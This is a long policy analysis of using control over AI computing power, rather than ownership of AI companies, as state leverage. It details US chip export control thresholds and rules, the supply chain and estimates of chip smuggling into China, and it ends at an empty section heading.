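# Controlling Computing Power Instead of AI Companies as a Source of State Leverage

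## Computing power as something governments can control

Computing power, or *compute*, is the processing capacity that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialized chips, which the leading developers now use by the hundreds of thousands. A government that wants strategic control over AI can own or direct the companies that make the models, or it can control the chips those companies depend on, along with the data centers that house them and the cloud services that rent them out. The United States adopted the second approach in October 2022, when it prohibited selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI.

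### Chips, data centers and the cloud

An AI chip is a processor designed for AI work in data centers. The best known is Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit for measuring computing power. For example, 100,000 *H100-equivalents* means hardware with the same peak performance as 100,000 H100s. In 2022, AI chips accounted for less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips of every kind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge. A rule can therefore target AI chips without restricting phones and game consoles.

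Companies use AI chips for training and inference. *Training* builds a model by processing a huge amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. *Inference* runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular product gives an enormous number of answers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and the other half went to research and training.

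Developers have found that a model's performance improves predictably as they put more compute and data into training it, a pattern they call scaling laws, so they have spent more on both. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

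Analysts measure the computation used in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the job would take one chip about 16,000 years, or 100,000 chips about two months. These figures assume that the chips run at full speed throughout, which they never do in a real training run.

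Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together in *data centers*, industrial halls with heavy power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the whole city of San Diego. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

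The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. This is called *cloud computing*, in which customers use a provider's machines over a network. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, with wide error margins, that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. A government can therefore reach many developers through the companies that rent them computing power. But chip rules also affect many firms that have no ambition to build frontier models, meaning models at or near the best capability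 of the day, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers.

### Who makes the chips, and who governs the makers

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced manufacturing. It relies on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed it data, and three firms produce it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, and the chips go to data centers.

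| Step | Main companies | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacturing of processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Cloud and data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Meta | United States, plus the country where the building stands |

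China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, and is trying to develop the other steps of production domestically. Outside China, the companies in the table do nearly all of this work.

Some steps in making AI chips give a government more leverage than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. The rest of that manufacturing went to phones, PCs and other devices, so a chip designer that needed more processors could outbid a phone maker. It could not get more memory this way, because almost no HBM went to other industries. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three HBM suppliers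 had effectively sold out.

HBM also shows that American authority extends beyond American firms. Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of US export controls effectively closed the Chinese market. Washington can do this because its export rules let it claim authority over some foreign goods as well as American ones.

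The Americans have had to bargain over ASML's exports. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the Dutch have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, and that they tightened controls on the next-best type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, in September 2023 after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo. A year later, the Dutch government took over export licensing for two older DUV models, so ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington, according to the company's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The arrangement still causes friction. In June 2026, after a report that the US commerce secretary feared an EUV machine had reached China, ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped one there.

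So the United States holds more of these levers than anyone else, and the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (which makes other chipmaking equipment) hold most of the rest. Other states can at best control the data centers on their own soil. This power is limited, because a government that seizes a data center cannot replace the chips when they wear out or become outdated.

### The case for governing AI through compute

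Sastry and his co-authors made the fullest argument for using this position. They argue that compute matters a great deal to frontier AI and that a government can control it. The second claim rests on four properties of compute.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws over 25 megawatts, and its owner needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two people cannot use the same processing time at once. It is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed and memory. Its *supply chain is concentrated*, so a regulator has few firms to deal with. Some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while the Leverhulme Centre notes that each dual-use (civilian and military) product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's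 control list has between 6 and 59.

Data and algorithms are harder to control than computing power because anyone who has a dataset or a research paper can copy it at almost no cost and still have the original. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is also hard to control, because nobody has a good measure of it and free societies rightly limit how far a state may control where researchers work.

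This contrast is sometimes overstated. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and algorithms "low" for excludability, but they rate data "medium", and they expected frontier developers to become more secretive. A company can also keep a training method secret for quite a while. Still, a government can stop the supply of chips at any time, while it cannot take back an algorithm once others have it.

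Each of the four properties has weak spots. Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what its computers are doing, and most large data centers run ordinary software. An operator could also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra expense. The amount of compute is also only a proxy for danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models need. A harmful model of that size would fall below any threshold set for frontier systems. The most serious problem may be that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

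A government might control computing power instead of simply punishing harmful uses because a finished model is hard to contain. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and thieves can steal the file that holds the model's parameters. By then, the chance to intervene through hardware has mostly gone. This is a persuasive argument for controlling the computing power used in training, but it also means that such controls are much less effective at restricting the use of a model that already exists and that anyone can download.

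Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in who gets regulated and how. Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this "healthy". Critics of licensing large-scale compute similarly worry that it would protect the companies that already have plenty of it.

### The rival route: owning or directing the companies

Full nationalization would put frontier developers under state ownership. The US government formed the railroad Conrail out of bankrupt private lines in 1976 and took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009, but both were rescues of companies whose owners had little left to defend. Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business. A takeover would be very expensive and would lead to years of litigation. It would also remove the competition that many American policymakers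 credit for the country's lead in AI.

A more likely course is *soft nationalization*, in which the state leaves ownership in private hands and adds controls one at a time as its security worries grow. It might station officials inside a company or require security clearances for key researchers. Later, it might require its approval before large training runs, take a seat on the board, or hold a "golden share", a special share that lets it veto major decisions. The term is loose, and its mildest forms include reporting duties that most people would just call regulation.

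Controlling AI companies and controlling compute overlap, because some controls on compute, such as permits for buying advanced chips or a state body that allocates them, also count as control of the companies. A government that allocated every chip in the country would be running the AI industry even if it owned no shares in it. Still, company control gives a government power over the people and decisions inside a company, and possibly the models themselves, while compute control gives it power over a physical input from outside the company.

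Controlling AI companies and controlling computing power each have a limitation. The US government could put an official on OpenAI's board, but it has no means of putting one on the board of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Controls on chips can affect both companies. But a board member can ask what the next model is for and vote against it, which a chip supplier usually cannot do.

### Four powers

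Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Comparing compute with company control calls for a slightly different division, because "enforcement" can mean cutting someone off or holding them to terms, and a government may be able to do one without the other. Four powers are worth separating:

- *Denial* is the power to stop someone, for instance by refusing to let a developer buy chips.
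- *Visibility* is knowing who is training or running AI models, and on what scale.
- *Conditions* means granting access on terms, such as a chip sale that goes through only if the buyer accepts inspections.
- *Direction* is deciding what developers build and how people use it.

Denial and visibility closely resemble two concepts from international relations. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) disputed the liberal view that global networks spread power around. They argued that newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so much of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out of it. This corresponds to denial, and they call it the *chokepoint effect*. The state can also gather the information that flows through the hub, which corresponds to visibility. They call this the *panopticon effect*, after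 Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a single guard could watch every inmate.

They argue that a state needs both a hub on its own soil and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Their two main cases differ on the second requirement. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the messaging network that banks around the world rely on, both to collect information and to cut countries off, so long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be shut out.

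The theory needs adjusting before it fits chips. Farrell and Newman tested it on flows of messages and offered only anecdotal evidence for supply chains. Every message passes through the hub, but a chip leaves the factory once, and its maker may learn little afterward about where it is or what it does. The chokepoint in AI therefore lies mostly with the firms that make chips and chipmaking machines, while the panopticon, if there is one, lies with the cloud companies. They can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. The traffic can help distinguish inference for the public from training, since only the former needs a constant stream of it.

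The conditions a government sets on selling or renting computing power mean little if it cannot detect a breach or act on one. A cloud provider can end a customer's access, but a chip that has already shipped keeps working for whoever has it unless its designer built in a way to disable it.

Controlling compute seems least suited to directing what AI developers build. A government can favor some projects by giving them subsidized computing time, as the American and British public AI research programs do for academics. It could also, in principle, buy a large reserve of compute and use it to speed up or slow down the whole field. But the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or one for cyberattacks. A government that owned the AI company could find out which by asking its engineers, but one that controlled only the compute could not tell from the records a cloud provider normally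 keeps.

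## How export controls on AI chips work

A US export license is permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need one. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments before changing a rule. BIS has changed its rules on AI chips every year since 2022, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

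### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a server maker in California wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data center operator in Shanghai. It first has to classify the chip by finding its entry on the government's list of controlled goods. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the one for AI chips is 3A090. Servers containing these chips have a separate entry, 4A090, but whether the control applies still depends on the chips.

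A chip's place in 3A090 depends mainly on its *total processing performance* (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines in a technical note. In simplified form:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers processed

The official formula has an extra factor of 2 because it counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one step, while chipmakers' data sheets count it as two. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

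Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both. If a chip's TPP varies with the type of arithmetic, the exporter must use the highest figure. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS does not count the higher speed.

Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top category, 3A090.a, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 19. A second category, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker data center chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in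 gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

The exporter then checks the destination. It needs a license to export to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to a wider group that the US government associates with security or missile risks, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. A November 2026 rule, mostly about remote access to chips, added Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

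The rule also covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. The exporter would therefore need a license to ship to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Dublin, but not to ship the same chips to an Irish company there.

The exporter applies through a government website and states the total TPP of the order, here about 15.8 million. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends largely on the *review policy*, the default that the regulations tell officials to start from. Under a presumption of approval, which BIS adopted in 2023 for most buyers in places like Vietnam, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the exporter can show why they should grant it, and few exporters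 apply. Case-by-case review falls between the two.

An application to export the 1,000 H100s to Shanghai faced a presumption of denial until January 2026. Since then, officials have reviewed such applications case by case. BIS changed only this review policy, which is much easier to change and reverse than the H100's classification.

### Chips made outside the United States

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia go to their buyers without entering the United States. Export controls apply to these chips through the *foreign direct product rule*, which makes some foreign goods subject to US law because of the technology used to make them. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has three tests.

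One test concerns how the chip was made. A chip meets this test if it is the direct product of certain technology or software under US jurisdiction, such as American chip design software, or if the factory relies on equipment that is itself a product of US technology. A single machine is enough if it is essential to production, and testing machines count. American companies supply so much of the equipment in advanced chip factories that practically every AI chip meets the test.

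The chip must also fall under 3A090 or a related entry, so the rule doesn't cover ordinary chips. The last test is the chip's destination. At first the seller had to know that the chip was going to a listed country, or to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, wherever that company was located. BIS extended this test to the whole world in January 2025 and kept the wider scope in its November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. A foreign-made AI chip is therefore subject to US law wherever it goes, though whether it needs a license still depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. Many of the restrictions on buyers and uses apply only if the seller knows that the buyer or use is restricted. But knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a seller can't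 avoid these restrictions by not asking.

The same rule prevents Chinese chip designers from using TSMC. A Chinese company can design a processor with a TPP of 10,000 on its own, but TSMC would need an American license to make it. The rule is much broader for some companies on the Entity List, the US government's register of restricted foreign organizations. For them, it covers any product of the listed technology, including phone processors. This broader version has applied to Huawei since 2020.

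Chip manufacturers can't always tell what a customer's chip is for, so in January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring them to presume that certain advanced processors are 3A090.a data center chips unless they can establish otherwise. The presumption doesn't apply to approved chip designers. Other designers have to show the manufacturer that their chips fall outside that category, which moves much of the work of checking from BIS to manufacturers such as TSMC.

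China could get around these controls by building its own factories, so the United States also controls the machines those factories need. The October 2022 rule required licenses for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and it restricted how American citizens and residents could help those factories. Foreign toolmakers could still sell equipment that their American competitors could not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, addressed sales of foreign machines in two ways.

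*Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists two new rules. One covers a short list of advanced machines going to any buyer in China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a longer list of machines, but only for particular companies on the Entity List. Both can apply to a foreign machine merely because it contains a component, such as a chip, from a factory that uses US technology. Almost every modern machine contains chips, so this is a very broad claim of authority. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to run similar controls, partly to press governments that had not yet agreed to do so.

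The same December 2024 rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a Chinese company needs even if it makes its own processors. BIS put HBM under a new heading, 3A090.c, in the existing entry 3A090. The foreign direct product rule already covered everything in 3A090, so it now applied to HBM stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix too.

These rules work because the companies they apply to depend on American suppliers and customers. TSMC can't run its factories without American machines, software and spare parts, and most of its customers for AI chips are American. China is trying to build a manufacturer with no such ties, which could ignore the foreign direct product rule.

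### Designing below the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the original controls in its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. BIS justified them by writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens. The rule covered China and Macau, and it applied only to chips that both had a processing performance of at least 4,800, by a measure close to today's TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

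Nvidia's best chip before the H100, the A100, narrowly exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and both modified chips were legal to sell to China. The second limit made some sense, because chips that exchange data slowly are harder to combine for a large training run. But customers could partly make up for the slower exchange with clever programming, and a year later BIS concluded that chips outside its controls could offer "nearly comparable" training capability.

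The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the limit on data exchange, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also introduced performance density, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. The 2022 rule would not have controlled a chip with a TPP of 2,000, though eight of them together match an H100. If that chip measures 200 square millimeters, its performance density is 10 and it now needs a license.

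In 2023, BIS also extended the license requirement to the wider group of countries and introduced the headquarters test. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b starts to cover chips of its density. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if its density reaches 3.2, but the H20's density is only 2.9 because Nvidia kept the H100's large processor and turned off most of its computing units. Nvidia also modified a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,300. The version for China, the RTX 4090 D, has a TPP of about 4,700.

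The H20 was better than its TPP suggests, because TPP counts only arithmetic and Nvidia could cut the arithmetic while improving the memory. The chip could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. This matters greatly for inference because a chip has to keep rereading the model's parameters as it produces an answer. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license for the H20 after all, because of the chip's memory and data-exchange speeds. Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

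Selling these chips was compliance rather than evasion, because the published threshold defined what Nvidia could sell. The 2023 rule still had some effect, since the H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. Matching one H100 in TPP would take nearly seven H20s, along with more electricity and networking equipment. However, a limit on each chip does not limit how many chips a customer buys.

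### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration also tried to limit the quantity of chips exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any country. BIS argued that exporting them anywhere, even to an ally with good controls, created some risk of theft or diversion to China. It also acknowledged that the world would lose much of AI's benefit if foreign companies could not get chips, and that American developers might need to build large data centers abroad.

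The compromise had three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could continue to buy chips almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world had quotas, which BIS measured in TPP. The basic quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each.

Buyers could get chips beyond the quota in two ways. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count against it. Companies could also apply to become a *validated end user*, which gave them much larger allowances if they met security requirements. The rule split this status into "universal" and "national" versions, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could use the universal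 version to build data centers in many countries, provided they kept most of their computing power at home or in allied states.

The rule also controlled some finished models. BIS reasoned that a model's design and code are often public or easy to reconstruct, while its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, are expensive to create and easy to copy. It therefore required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those with private weights, above a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Models with public weights were exempt because licensing cannot control the export of a file that is already on the internet. Developers could therefore have avoided the control by publishing their models' weights, an incentive that conflicted with the rule's security purpose.

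The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious use of chips as leverage so far. Almost any country that wanted a large AI industry would have had to accept American terms on security and ownership. This broad reach was also a weakness because it provoked opposition. The legal publisher Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* describes considerable opposition from both allies and industry. Poland and Switzerland resented being placed in the middle tier, and American companies complained that the rule would push customers toward foreign suppliers.

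The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the decision came 48 hours before companies had to start complying. BIS promised to formally repeal and replace the rule. The repeal came only in November 2026, so the rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, though officials had orders not to enforce it.

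The 2023 headquarters test, which covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, was originally in its own section of the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips into the section that contained the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the headquarters test still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not clarify until May 31, 2026 that a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a license for advanced computing items wherever it was located. BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this test had applied continuously since November 2023. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* instead presented it as a new restriction, and cited an industry source's estimate to Reuters that hundreds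 of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime.

BIS has the better legal argument, since it had never announced an end to the headquarters test. But a rule that sellers reasonably doubt for a year will not stop many sales. The guidance also let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice. Even if the estimate is far too high, the episode suggests that unclear drafting can undermine a chip control about as much as smuggling.

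### Selling the H200 to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, and BIS made the change official the next month. The H200 is far better than the H20. It has the same processing power as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit, and has more and faster memory. In the BIS statement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The government, which in 2022 had treated Chinese access to such chips as a danger in itself, now treated sales under controlled conditions as an advantage for the United States.

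The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, sets the terms under which exporters get case-by-case review of their license applications. The bureau can still refuse a license to an exporter that meets the terms.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit closes the gap that the H20 had exposed. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips.

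The total TPP of a chip sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP that American customers have received of the same chip for use in the United States, or one chip for every two. The count starts when the chip first went on sale, so an established product begins with a large allowance. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for instance, China's limit would be 500,000, or ten times the basic quota that the AI Diffusion Rule set for Switzerland. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore no allowance, so chipmakers no longer have a reason to design another H20 just under the new limits.

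*American supply.* The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. It must also show that making chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans. This is hard to prove when the whole industry is short of memory, and a strict official could use the requirement to refuse almost any application.

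Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial stake in the sale, and it may test a sample that it chooses from the batch. Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy, so chips that TSMC made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China. This also lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

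The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to companies on the Entity List, and these users may not access them remotely either. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and guards the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

A part of the last condition that received little attention applies when the buyer rents out the chips. Unless BIS agrees, neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from releasing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, because anyone could then obtain the weights. It is unclear whether BIS intended this, but the condition restricts much more than who may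 own a chip.

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory in California can measure a chip's performance, and Nvidia's sales records show how many H200s it has shipped. It is much harder to find out who logs into a server in Shanghai six months later. BIS can ask for documents, but it depends on the buyer to produce them, and the buyer's government may prefer that the buyer withhold them. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that in recent enforcement cases, a customer's written assurances were not enough when other facts pointed to a violation. This makes exporters more careful before a sale but gives them little information about what happens afterward.

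BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year under the new policy, so officials may be able to examine each one closely. But a single application can cover a very large number of chips, so one mistaken approval could matter a great deal.

### When to move the threshold

Chips improve quickly, so a fixed threshold covers a different share of the available chips with each new generation. The table compares the limits with actual products over time, using figures from the manufacturers' specifications.

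| Chip | TPP | Relevant feature | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Exchanges data with other chips at 600 GB/s | License required from October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | Data exchange cut to 400 GB/s | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | Data exchange cut to 400 GB/s | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Performance density of 2.9 | Free until April 2025 |
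| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Memory speed of 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Memory speed of 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Memory speed of 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

In 2022, BIS set the threshold at a TPP of 4,800, just below that of the A100, which was then two years old. By the time the B200 came out, the best American chip had more than seven times that TPP. If the government leaves the threshold alone, the gap between what American and Chinese buyers can get grows with each generation of chips. Chinese companies then have more reason to buy from Huawei, and American chipmakers lose more sales. If the government raises the threshold to keep pace, China gets steadily more powerful chips and the gap stays the same.

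Whether the limit on chip exports should stay fixed or rise as chips improve depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China from reaching some dangerous capability, such as simulating a nuclear weapon, the limit should stay fixed, because a new Nvidia product does not raise the amount of computing power that capability takes. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, only the gap between the two countries matters, and selling China older chips may be acceptable as long as the newest are held back. The stated reasons for the 2022 rule mostly concerned the first aim, while Kessler's defense of the H200 sales makes sense only under something like the second.

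BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the 2026 limit of 21,000 to fit them. The limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X and far below the B200. This is fine as a commercial decision, but it gives no principle for the next decision. By mid-2026, the most advanced chips at stake included Nvidia's Rubin, which made the H200 two generations old. The argument that had justified selling the H200 would soon apply to the B200.

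A threshold also affects products that nobody meant to control. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, had already passed 4,800 when BIS wrote the 2023 rule. The agency created a lighter procedure for such cards, under which an exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China and waits 25 days for an objection. This was a sensible fix, but BIS will have to keep making more of them, because it based the rule's thresholds on the chips of the time and gaming cards keep getting faster.

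## What chip controls have done to China's computing power and models

The United States introduced chip controls to limit the computing power available to Chinese organizations, and therefore the AI models they could build. Chinese companies have obtained hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, but they still have far less compute than American companies, and their data centers are small by American standards. Their best models nevertheless trail the best American ones by only a few months.

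### Smuggled chips

There are no sales figures for smuggled chips, so any estimate has to start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

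Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, first from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and then from chips reaching buyers in China. For the first estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations. These covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases made up nine-tenths of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

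Epoch AI then assumed that the known cases were about a quarter of the total, partly because investigators seem to catch a similar share of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That assumption alone would turn 282,000 into over 1.1 million. The model's median was only about 530,000 because it also allowed for false allegations and chips that never reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, for example, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, though other passages suggest they think at least half of the total arrived.

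The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and journalists can count them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling and got a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

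The weakest input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, a range so wide that smuggling could be either a minor source of China's chips or its main one. Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents on an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers from the same source. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another big indictment could easily change all of these estimates.

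The smugglers' methods are fairly simple. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in four American prosecutions with eleven defendants in total. A front company buys the hardware legally from an American supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. One front company was a real estate firm in Tampa, Florida. A license requirement on the first sale does little to stop this if the buyer looks legitimate.

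Megaspeed shows how hard it can be even to establish that chips are missing. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, for at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China. Epoch AI counts them among the alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none went there.

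The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and Senator Maria Cantwell has since challenged its handling of the case. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), so sales continued for at least five months after officials first had concerns. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments gave an update on the criminal investigation in their *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (US Department of Justice, 2026). Megaspeed responded that it takes its duty to obey US export law "extremely seriously", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

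### Legal imports and Beijing's limits

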